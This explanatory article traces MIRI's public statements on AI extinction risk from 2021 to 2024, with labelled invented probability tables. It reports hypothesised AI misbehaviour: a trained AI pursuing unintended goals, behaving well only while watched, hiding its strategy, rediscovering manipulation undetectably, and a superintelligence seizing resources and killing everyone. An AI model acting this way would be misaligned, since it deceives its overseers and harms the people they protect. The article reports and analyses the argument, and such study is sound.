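# Did MIRI's near-certainty about AI extinction change after 2023?

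## What MIRI claims, and what would count as a change

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Its best-known representatives are its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. In 2023 MIRI told the public that building smarter-than-human AI would very probably kill everyone. It put policy and communications ahead of research in 2024, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book whose title expresses no doubt, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whether Yudkowsky and Soares have become more or less certain since 2023 depends on which of their claims one means.

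### MIRI before 2021

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He dropped that assumption once he began to ask how anyone would give a machine good goals, and around 2003 the institute turned to that problem instead. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book, he describes himself as a former "accelerationist".

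From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about reasoning well and about threats to human survival. It took its current name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and moved that year to theoretical research on how goal-directed reasoners work. Soares joined in 2014 and became executive director a year later, according to Collier's *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book. In 2017 MIRI started a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. Soares was most excited by its search for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the method of many small automatic adjustments that developers use to train today's neural networks. He hoped that AI built differently would be easier to direct toward good goals.

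In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he still had some hope for the underlying ideas. One problem was that the work was going too slowly given how soon he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, might arrive. MIRI's research leaders were also "quite pessimistic" about most of other researchers' proposals, but they were still looking for a technical plan with a real chance of working. The update gave no probability of extinction. These low hopes for the research therefore predate the public warnings of 2023 and cannot count as a change after them.

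### Superintelligence, alignment and fast takeoff

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all mental abilities. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction Risk from AI* (2024) applies this definition to economic, scientific and military work. In the podcast conversation *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares uses "intelligence" to mean the quality that separates humans from mice, rather than the everyday sense that separates nerds from jocks. This ability took humans from the savanna, where they had hardly any tools, to nuclear weapons.

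Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long introduction to the subject posted on its website in February 2025, divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe in the hands of a very powerful system. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system, which MIRI considers the more fundamental difficulty. Developers of a modern AI set up a process that uses huge amounts of data to adjust the numbers inside a network, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell from those numbers what goals the system will end up pursuing. They can test how it behaves, but a system may behave well because it has the intended goals or because behaving well is to its advantage while people are watching.

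MIRI's argument for extinction starts from there. An AI that can carry out long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing some goal despite obstacles. Current training methods will very likely give it a goal that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the AI would compete with people for the things they need to live. Soares compares this to builders who destroy an ants' nest while putting up a skyscraper, without hating the ants. A superintelligence would win that competition. Its makers would not get a second attempt. Researchers can learn from an alignment method that fails on a weak system, but if it fails on a system strong enough to take over, nobody would be able to use the lesson.

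The more suddenly strong AI systems arrive, the less practice researchers get on weak ones. Fast takeoff is a rapid jump from AI below human level to AI far above it, and its extreme form is nicknamed "foom". The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI that is good at AI research produces AI that is even better at it. Soares adds that there may be hidden thresholds. A chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human's, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, and an observer of early primates would have struggled to tell when that was about to happen. Collier argues that MIRI's case requires fast takeoff; Yudkowsky denies that it does.

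### A conditional claim and an overall probability

The firmest claim MIRI's leaders make is conditional. In the book's full wording, which Lawfare quotes, everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, so they do not think every possible superintelligence would be fatal. The short form, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", omits the qualifications about current techniques and understanding. MIRI was already using it in the September 2024 briefing, a year before it became a book title.

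The overall probability that AI kills everyone depends partly on whether anyone will build superintelligence, which the conditional claim doesn't cover. People in the field often ask each other for a similar figure, called p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. The answers are hard to compare. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some things a speaker may mean: that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years, or soon after AGI if AGI arrives, or soon after superintelligence if that arrives. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which collects figures from well-known people, warns that the definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing. Listeners also interpret the same figure differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty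 inside an AI company, while almost nobody outside would accept such odds from a plane or a drug.

Yudkowsky himself dislikes the term. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully, and that it works socially as a kind of astrological sign. He also wants any such probability to be "action-conditional", that is, to come with an assumption about what people do. He would rather ask which minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction. The post goes on to recommend a separation that removes much of the confusion, between doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and doom all things considered. As a formula:

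**overall probability = chance that someone builds superintelligence by a given date × chance that everyone dies if they do**

The formula leaves out other ways AI might kill everyone, which play little part in MIRI's argument. The numbers in this table are invented, and nobody at MIRI has endorsed them.

| Invented case | Someone builds it by the date | Everyone dies if they do | Overall probability |
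|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 5% chance of a lasting halt | 95% | 95% | about 90% |
| A lasting halt becomes likelier: 10% | 90% | 95% | about 86% |
| Alignment looks a little easier | 95% | 90% | about 86% |
| Same views as the starting point, earlier date | 40% | 95% | 38% |

In the second case, a person has become more hopeful about governments but has not changed their mind about the technology. In the third, they have become more hopeful about the technology instead, and the total is the same. Someone who hears only that a p(doom) fell from 90% to 86% cannot tell which of these happened. The last case shows why the time period matters, since a person can be almost sure that superintelligence would be fatal and still give a modest probability of extinction in the next few years.

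The second factor also averages over all the ways someone might build superintelligence, while MIRI's conditional claim covers only methods like today's. One reader of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objected to the post's split on this ground, arguing that the builders will use the techniques of their time, so a figure for present techniques may greatly overstate the real danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of death is 98% with present methods and 30% with much better ones. If there is a 5% chance that the builders have the better methods, the second factor is about 95%. If that chance rises to 25%, the factor falls to 81%, even though the speaker's estimate for present methods is still 98%. A long delay could have this effect, and MIRI's briefing called for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

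In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership also puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response. This figure assumes no such response, so it is not the overall probability, which also depends on how likely governments are to act. It is not the probability of extinction if someone builds superintelligence either, because it includes the chance that no company succeeds. It is the chance that someone builds superintelligence without such a response, multiplied by the chance of extinction if they do. Anyone who holds this figure must therefore put the second chance above 90% as well.

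### Held, sharpened or softened

Besides the conditional claim and the overall probability, MIRI's argument for the claim and the tone in which its leaders state it can change over time. Each of the four can change without the others.

| What may change | Held | Sharpened | Softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional claim | Same condition, outcome and confidence | The condition covers more ways of building superintelligence, or confidence rises | The condition narrows, the outcome becomes milder, or confidence falls |
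| Overall probability | The total for the same date stays about the same | The total rises | The total falls, even if only because a halt looks likelier |
| Supporting argument | The same premises carry the conclusion | The authors need fewer premises, or bring better evidence for them | The authors weaken or lose a premise that the conclusion needs |
| Tone | As blunt as before, and as hopeful or hopeless | Blunter wording, fewer hedges | More hedges, or more expressions of hope |

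Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, makes a softer conditional claim. In a public statement quoted by Axios, he said he expects building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" to lead to a permanent loss of control, in which case "most people could die". His condition is close to MIRI's, but the outcome is milder and less certain, since he says most people "could" die rather than that everyone will. If Yudkowsky or Soares adopted this view, their claim would have softened, even though it would still sound alarming.

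Confidence is harder to read from a text. Near-certainty means confidence of roughly 95% or more, or wording that admits no serious chance of the opposite. The wording often has to decide the matter, because flat statements give no number. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms says the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, which is a separate thesis from the claim that readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. That is a fair point about what the book sets out to prove. But someone who flatly says "everyone dies" is telling readers that they see no serious chance of survival, and it is reasonable to hold them to that.

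A change of wording between two documents is weak evidence of a change in view. In *The Problem* alone, MIRI calls extinction "the expected outcome", gives a figure of upward of 90%, and states flatly that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. If these phrases had appeared in three different years, a reader could easily have taken them for a hardening of opinion. Better evidence would be a different probability for the same condition and date, or a plain statement by the authors that they have changed their minds.

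A change in the argument is hard to judge when a premise disappears. If Yudkowsky and Soares stop relying on fast takeoff and show that the conclusion follows without it, their argument has become stronger because it needs fewer assumptions. If they stop mentioning fast takeoff but the conclusion still depends on it, the argument has become weaker, even though the conclusion is the same.

What MIRI and its leaders say publicly may differ from what they privately believe. MIRI also noted in its strategy update that its people had different levels of hope for technical alignment research, so a more hopeful statement from one researcher does not show that Yudkowsky or Soares has changed his mind.

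## What MIRI's leaders said in 2022 and 2023

Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early September 2021 he answered questions in an online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When one guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could, he said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He said people could hope for a "miracle", meaning that some part of his picture of AI would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way, and could prepare to make use of it.

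### Before ChatGPT

Another guest asked whether the trouble was mainly technical or social. Yudkowsky said it was technical, and that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AGI first, someone else to have it about a year later, and Facebook's researchers, intelligence agencies and hobbyists to start getting it within another two years. He thought a careful group in the lead might hold back, but would not have time to align an AGI powerful enough to stop all the others. The guest objected that this sounded like humanity failing to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, "but Earth was never going to go down that route". Eighteen months later he publicly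 asked governments for something close to such a shutdown.

In the chat, Yudkowsky said it was "very, very clear" that if alignment research and AI capabilities both kept advancing at their present rates, the result would be "everybody dying very quickly".

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a bleaker post, usually known as "Death with Dignity". Its title announced this as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival was "unattainable", people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. This was a forecast of what would actually happen, so it belongs with the overall probability rather than the conditional claim. It already reflected his low opinion of the people building AI. If DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both backed off, he expected Facebook to destroy the world about a year later.

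He put the chance of survival so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Yet he also defined dignity on a scale that has no place for a true zero. The scale is humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives:

**dignity = log₂ (p / (1 − p))**

Each doubling of the odds adds one unit. A hypothetical project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, as does one that raises it from 50% to 67%. People can therefore compare projects that all leave survival very unlikely. The comparison would be meaningless if the chance were exactly zero, because doubling zero changes nothing, so Yudkowsky cannot have meant his 0% literally.

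He allowed that humanity might survive if he was wrong about something fundamental, but he warned readers not to count on it. He wrote that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket is more likely to explode sooner than to land where they wanted on half the fuel.

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fool's Day and ended it with a teasing exchange about whether it was a joke, so readers had reason to doubt that he was serious. A MIRI colleague soon explained, in a comment that both Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and that last exchange were jokes. The rest was what Yudkowsky believed, although he was using "0%" loosely. The colleague also guessed that one reason for the post was that both men had moved over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". Soares had been more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation between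 important people in AI impressed him, but he had later lowered his estimate again. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to an even chance.

### No method, one try and too little time

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has 43 numbered points. He said he would accept an AGI that carried out some huge engineering task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all of the difficulty was in getting to "less than certainty of killing literally everyone".

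This is near-certainty, but it is conditional. He was answering people who thought humanity could survive AGI on "anything remotely remotely resembling the current pathway", or on another path that developers could easily switch to. He used a very similar qualification in TIME nine months later. He also denied that alignment was impossible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

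Without the textbook, nobody had a method for inner alignment, and Yudkowsky argued that training on exactly the right target would not achieve it. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people very strictly for leaving descendants, but they came to want other things and invented contraception once they had the technology.

He had given a simpler example in the 2021 chat. If developers trained a young AI to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts and then made it much more capable, he expected its general grasp of arithmetic to override the exception. He thought that training a weak AI not to manipulate people would fail in the same way, because manipulation is useful for so many goals that a stronger AI would rediscover it in forms its makers couldn't detect.

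One guest disagreed, arguing that an AI would need deep corrections, not surface patches, before it could be useful on complex problems at all. The guest thought an AI was unlikely to follow human wishes for years and then suddenly switch, and that attentive designers would see signs beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent system would hide what it was doing as part of its strategy, so good behaviour from a less intelligent system proved little. No system in 2021 was capable enough to settle this. Steve Omohundro, who took part under his own name, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic, since he thought mathematical proof could constrain intelligent systems.

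Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having only one try at aligning an AI strong enough to kill everyone. He wrote in "AGI Ruin" that scientists with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which alignment ideas work.

Yudkowsky thought time was short because the knowledge and the computer chips were spreading. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The leading developer could prevent this only through a "pivotal act", his term for using an AGI to take a single action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. He gave the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, but said he didn't advocate it. He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to carry out such an act, so the leading developer would have to align a very powerful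 system on the first try, within about two years.

It is less clear how much this case depended on fast takeoff. In one of the 43 points, Yudkowsky called fast gains in capability likely and warned that they might cause many alignment failures at once. His colleague Rob Bensinger gave a sudden jump more prominence. The first of the ten reasons in Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) is his expectation that AGI able to do science would vastly outperform people "immediately (or very quickly)". But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that AI might well stay at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before any "foom", and that it wasn't clear this would help. His arguments about goals and retries depend on the methods that work on weak systems failing on strong ones, whether or not the jump between them is sudden.

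### The public statements of 2023

ChatGPT brought Yudkowsky a much larger audience, and some of his colleagues became more worried. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Some of them now thought it more plausible that developers could reach world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of the MIRI researchers who answered expected AGI within ten years. The new models therefore strengthened the argument that there was too little time, but the arguments about method and retries were already complete.

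Yudkowsky did not claim that the chatbots of 2023 were themselves lethal. Bankless' *Full Transcript* of its February 2023 interview with him opens with a clip in which he says, "This thing alone cannot end the world." But he thought the money going into AI would probably "end up actually accomplishing something". When Dwarkesh Patel worried in the podcast interview *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) that calls for a moratorium would look like crying wolf, because existing systems weren't yet dangerous, Yudkowsky answered, "I'm not saying they are."

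Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known statement, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023. He wrote it in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said that he and many other researchers expect the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like ..." to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

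Yudkowsky used "most likely" to mean more than the most probable of several outcomes, which could have a probability of only 40%. In the next sentence, he says he means "the obvious thing that would happen", not some remote chance. He repeated the claim several times in the article and in notes he added on 31 March, but the condition and his confidence vary from one version to another.

| Outcome in Yudkowsky's words | Condition | Confidence |
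|---|---|---|
| "literally everyone on Earth will die" | Someone builds superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances | "most likely result", "the obvious thing that would happen" |
| Every human "and all biological life on Earth dies shortly thereafter" | Someone builds a "too-powerful AI, under present conditions" | "I expect" |
| "we are all going to die" | "If we actually do this", with alignment research far behind | No hedge |
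| "everyone will die" (31 March) | Anyone, anywhere, builds a sufficiently powerful AI "under anything remotely like present conditions" | No hedge |
| "I expect that we all die" (31 March) | None | "I expect" |

Except in the last row, Yudkowsky is making a conditional claim. "Current circumstances" is a broad phrase, but he explains much of what it covers. He writes that a person could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that this would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights", and probably AI that isn't made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", as today's neural networks are. The condition therefore includes the state of the science and how carefully people prepare, as well as the training method. If researchers learned how to align a superintelligence and developers prepared properly, the claim would not apply.

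Yudkowsky gave the same reasons more briefly in TIME. He said that nobody had a plan, since OpenAI intended to have some future AI do "our AI alignment homework" and DeepMind had no plan at all. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He also said that a mistake on the first try would leave nobody alive to try again.

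The last row of the table gives his overall forecast. In the article he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and in the notes he admitted that he did not expect governments to agree. He added that if a coalition of nuclear powers did decide to act, "maybe we wouldn't die". In 2021 he had dismissed a worldwide halt as something Earth would never do and had hoped for a technical surprise. By March 2023 he was presenting the halt to readers as the main chance of survival, although he still expected extinction.

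Yudkowsky also gave a short TED talk in 2023, which MIRI recommended to newcomers. In a discussion below the online copy of MIRI's 2024 strategy update, a staff member wrote that both the talk and the TIME article stress that alignment is an open problem, but do not detail exactly how hard Yudkowsky thinks it is. Policymakers could fairly easily confirm that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but it would be much harder for them to check a claim that the solution is probably generations away. So the talk is poor evidence that Yudkowsky had become less certain, even where it sounds milder than his 2022 posts.

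### Differences inside MIRI

Yudkowsky wrote or spoke nearly all of these statements himself, and not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as he was. The colleague who explained "Death with Dignity" said that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances very low. Not everyone on the research team did. Only five MIRI researchers had answered the colleague's survey a year earlier, and their estimates of a bad outcome ran from 66% to 98%. Five answers are too few to establish the typical view, but they show that some of the staff were well short of near-certainty.

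Soares's view is harder to determine. In the January 2024 discussion, the staff member wrote that Soares had not flatly said that alignment is extremely difficult, but believed that Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" does call it "lethally difficult". The staff member inferred that a breakthrough in alignment might surprise Soares less than Yudkowsky, and added that some other colleagues were "much more optimistic" than Soares.

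This is a colleague's cautious reading of Soares, and it concerns how hard the problem is rather than the chance of solving it in time. Someone can think that alignment might turn out to be manageable and still expect nobody to manage it before superintelligence arrives. According to MIRI's update, Soares and Yudkowsky agreed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this would produce.

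Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, recorded a different kind of disagreement in a footnote to the update. She thought that in the medium to long term MIRI could contribute more through research than public communication, and she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. She did not say how likely she thought extinction was.

Some readers thought MIRI was too confident. One, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, recalled that it had once been overconfident about how quickly it could build and align AI, and suspected that it was now overconfident about how hard alignment is. Another pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions. Slow progress by such a small group is weak evidence that progress will stay slow. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein replaced the idea. This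 objection applies mainly to Yudkowsky's claim that there was too little time. It doesn't provide the missing alignment method or a reason to expect one before superintelligence.

The staff member acknowledged that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. They also agreed with another commenter that if genuine progress on alignment turned out not to be so hard, people, including those in MIRI's own circle, should trust MIRI's views on other topics less.

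## MIRI's strategy documents of 2024

On 5 January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, posted its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Bourgon had been chief operating officer until he took over from Soares, who became president. He announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority for MIRI than research. MIRI had already begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and had turned towards communications and governance during 2023, as it explained at the end of 2024.

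### Less hope for research, slightly more for governments

Bourgon wrote that MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research, including its own, would progress quickly enough to prevent the extinction MIRI expected. Knowledge of how to align smarter-than-human systems seemed to fall far short of what was needed, and he said that most of the field was studying other questions or assuming the hard parts away. He also wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of the staff even more pessimistic, which MIRI repeated in its *May 2024 Newsletter*.

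Bourgon also gave figures from the staff poll of autumn 2023. Most of MIRI's researchers took part, and their median forecast was that AGI, as defined by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52. MIRI published no earlier poll, so these figures cannot show that its researchers had brought their forecasts forward, although Bourgon wrote that a wait of 30 years or more "no longer" seemed likely. The poll was about when AGI would arrive and doesn't show how many of the researchers expected anyone to survive it.

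Politics had gone better than MIRI expected. People outside the field had reacted quite reasonably to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and his TIME article. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent machine learning researchers, had warned publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Harlan Stewart (2024) recounted in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* that Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer opened the meeting by asking the guests for their p(doom), while other senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the beginning of the year.

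Until then MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. It had made little technical progress, but a halt seemed obviously difficult to negotiate and enforce. Bourgon said that MIRI changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the moderate success of its public statements had made persuasion look more promising.

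He concluded that the situation still looked bleak, but "a little less bleak" than it had a year before, and he attributed this slight new hope to the change in public conversation about AI. Policy efforts still seemed "very unlikely to save us", but MIRI preferred them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. He thought that even if governments refused to stop large training runs for now, early policy work might give them something to build on after an AI disaster that did not cause extinction.

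A person can become more hopeful overall while becoming more pessimistic about the technology. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a lasting halt a 2% chance and thinks there is a 95% chance that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Their overall probability of extinction is about 93%. A year later, they give the halt a 6% chance and raise the chance that superintelligence kills everyone to 97%. Their overall probability has fallen to about 91%, even though they now consider superintelligence more likely to be fatal. MIRI published no such figures, but Stewart said it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop AI development for a very long time.

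Some of this technical pessimism was about the schedule. If developers need fewer new ideas, alignment researchers have less time, but their problem is no harder. But Yudkowsky also wrote, in a Twitter exchange that a reader reposted below MIRI's update, that he no longer believed present civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would have to become more intelligent first, because academic institutions could not tell real alignment work from bogus work.

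In TIME, Yudkowsky had written that making superintelligence safe could easily take some 30 years, which sounds as if ordinary scientists could do it given enough time. By January 2024 he thought they would not finish even in 50 years. This is better evidence that his view changed than a different choice of adjective would be, because he said outright that he had previously believed something else. It also strengthens his conditional claim, since it implies that a superintelligence built by today's institutions would probably be fatal even after decades of further research.

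### Objections from inside and outside MIRI

Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, preferred research to public communication. In her footnote to the update, she accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but she wanted to redirect MIRI's research towards safety standards and the unsolved question of which measurements regulators should use. Philosophical arguments for the public seemed less useful to her than technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She doubted that much regulation would pass in the next one to three years, and expected more from persuading the companies and building an academic consensus.

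She got part of what she wanted. By April she and Peter Barnett were the two members of a new technical governance team, which researches how governments could regulate AI and check that developers comply. When MIRI restated its priorities in May, it listed this work alongside policy and communications, above alignment research.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought it overconfident. He had long wanted people to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, a course that Yudkowsky and Soares now favoured too. But he did not see how anyone could be so certain this early about how difficult alignment would be, and the MIRI arguments he had read had not persuaded him. He put the chance of doom through failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeds at about 50%, for a total of about 75%. He counted any future that loses most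 of its potential value as doom, even if people survive. Dai thought this risk more than enough to justify something like a pause, so he could support much of MIRI's policy without sharing its certainty.

Dai also thought MIRI was risking its credibility. If Yudkowsky was right that institutions could not recognise real alignment work, policymakers could not confirm that alignment was as hard as he said. Dai asked why MIRI relied so heavily on the difficulty of alignment when there were other reasons to slow down. In the next few years alignment might seem to progress, either because it had or because most people could not tell real progress from false. He feared that MIRI and its allies would then lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings.

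The MIRI staff member who accepted that MIRI should lose some trust if there was real progress also said that MIRI would argue directly against any apparent progress it thought was illusory. If the progress was real and major, MIRI would acknowledge it as a reason to be less confident that a shutdown was the right strategy. This commitment is useful because it specifies evidence that ought to change MIRI's position. Dai's difficulty remains, however, because MIRI would judge for itself which progress was real, and outsiders would have trouble checking its judgement.

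The staff member also explained why MIRI did not want to give more prominence to Dai's other reasons, one of which was that a small group might use AI to impose its values on everyone else. The staff member gave a "very low probability" to humans being able to control the first superintelligent systems. They also feared that if MIRI warned governments about the wrong people controlling AI, each government would decide to hurry to control AI first.

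The staff member quoted an essay in which Soares called it "flatly false" that his pessimism came from the technical difficulty of alignment. Soares described alignment as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", with the complication that people would probably kill themselves by accident within a few years of getting AGI. He had lost hope because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most researchers to see the need until it was too late. Soares may have become more pessimistic after writing the essay, since by January 2024 he too wanted people to enhance human intelligence first.

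### A deliberately blunt message

MIRI published its *2024 Communications Strategy* on 29 May 2024. Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, wrote that MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. As a "less dramatic request", MIRI asked governments and companies to prepare an off switch so that they could still stop later. Duleba expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken strong laws into ineffective compromises. She thought lawmakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that building misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, "including their children".

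Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, and she gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach. She said many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public, which left room for someone to state it plainly. Second, she thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. Third, and probably most important in her view, MIRI was asking for very drastic measures, and a softened message would never persuade anyone to take them. She accepted that this approach might lose MIRI some invitations in the short term, and that MIRI was very likely making some mistakes.

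MIRI had chosen to be blunt, so blunter wording in a later publication is poor evidence that its writers had become more certain. It would be equally wrong to dismiss the bluntness as exaggeration, because Duleba's whole defence of it was that MIRI was saying what it believed.

MIRI also decided early to separate its main claim from the qualifications. Duleba listed three projects: a new website, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for the nuance and complexity that the book would have to leave out. The book came out sixteen months later, with an online supplement. A qualification from 2023 that is missing from the book may be in the supplement, so its absence from the book doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer hold it.

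Duleba wanted MIRI to depend less on Yudkowsky. It already needed more of his time and energy than he had, and she wrote that it was not trying to increase his personal fame or influence, "quite the opposite". She hoped to find another spokesperson and invest heavily in them. MIRI had not managed this by the end of the year. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* lists three interviews and broadcasts as the year's best, and Yudkowsky was the MIRI speaker in all of them. Duleba stopped managing the communications team late in 2024 to work with him.

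### How certain MIRI sounded in 2024

The June entry in the table comes from MIRI's newsletter, which summarised Rob Bensinger's reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the widely discussed essay series *Situational Awareness*. Bensinger argued that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, and the newsletter quoted the sentence that later became the book's title.

| Month in 2024 | Condition | Outcome | Confidence |
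|---|---|---|---|
| January | Humanity rushes ahead with smarter-than-human AI | Human extinction | "very likely" |
| May | Someone builds misaligned smarter-than-human AI | Everyone dies | No hedge |
| June | Anyone builds superintelligence | Everyone dies | No hedge |
| December | Governments make no international effort to suspend frontier AI research | "extinction-level catastrophe" | "extremely likely" |
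| December, in a summary of MIRI's case for possible donors | People build superintelligence "before we're ready" | "extinction-grade catastrophe" | "likely" |

The table shows no steady trend. The mildest hedged version and one of the strongest come from the same December update. The versions also differ in their conditions. The May version is easier to accept than the June one because it covers only AI that is already misaligned, so a person could agree with it and still expect most developers to get alignment right. Duleba ruled out that optimistic reading elsewhere in the strategy, writing that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

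None of these statements includes a probability, so readers estimated MIRI's for themselves. One commenter on MIRI's May strategy, whose own figure was below 20%, wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% if there was no global pause. Seth Herd, an outsider who had studied MIRI's arguments at length, put its estimate at about 99% in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*. The two readings are compatible, but "above 80%" could also describe someone at 81%, who gives humanity almost a one in five chance and is well short of near-certainty.

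The commenter on the May strategy also complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything new that people could check before the catastrophe. In the commenter's view, anyone who understood AI well enough to be so confident about the end should be able to say something distinctive about the years before it. Another reader replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that those scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before the impact.

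This last reply seems right. A theory need not predict every intermediate event, but it should usually predict some of them. Another commenter offered the history of flight as an exception, since people could infer from birds that flight was possible long before anyone knew what a working aircraft would look like. That example supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, which few of MIRI's critics deny, but it gives much less support to a confident claim about what superintelligence would do.

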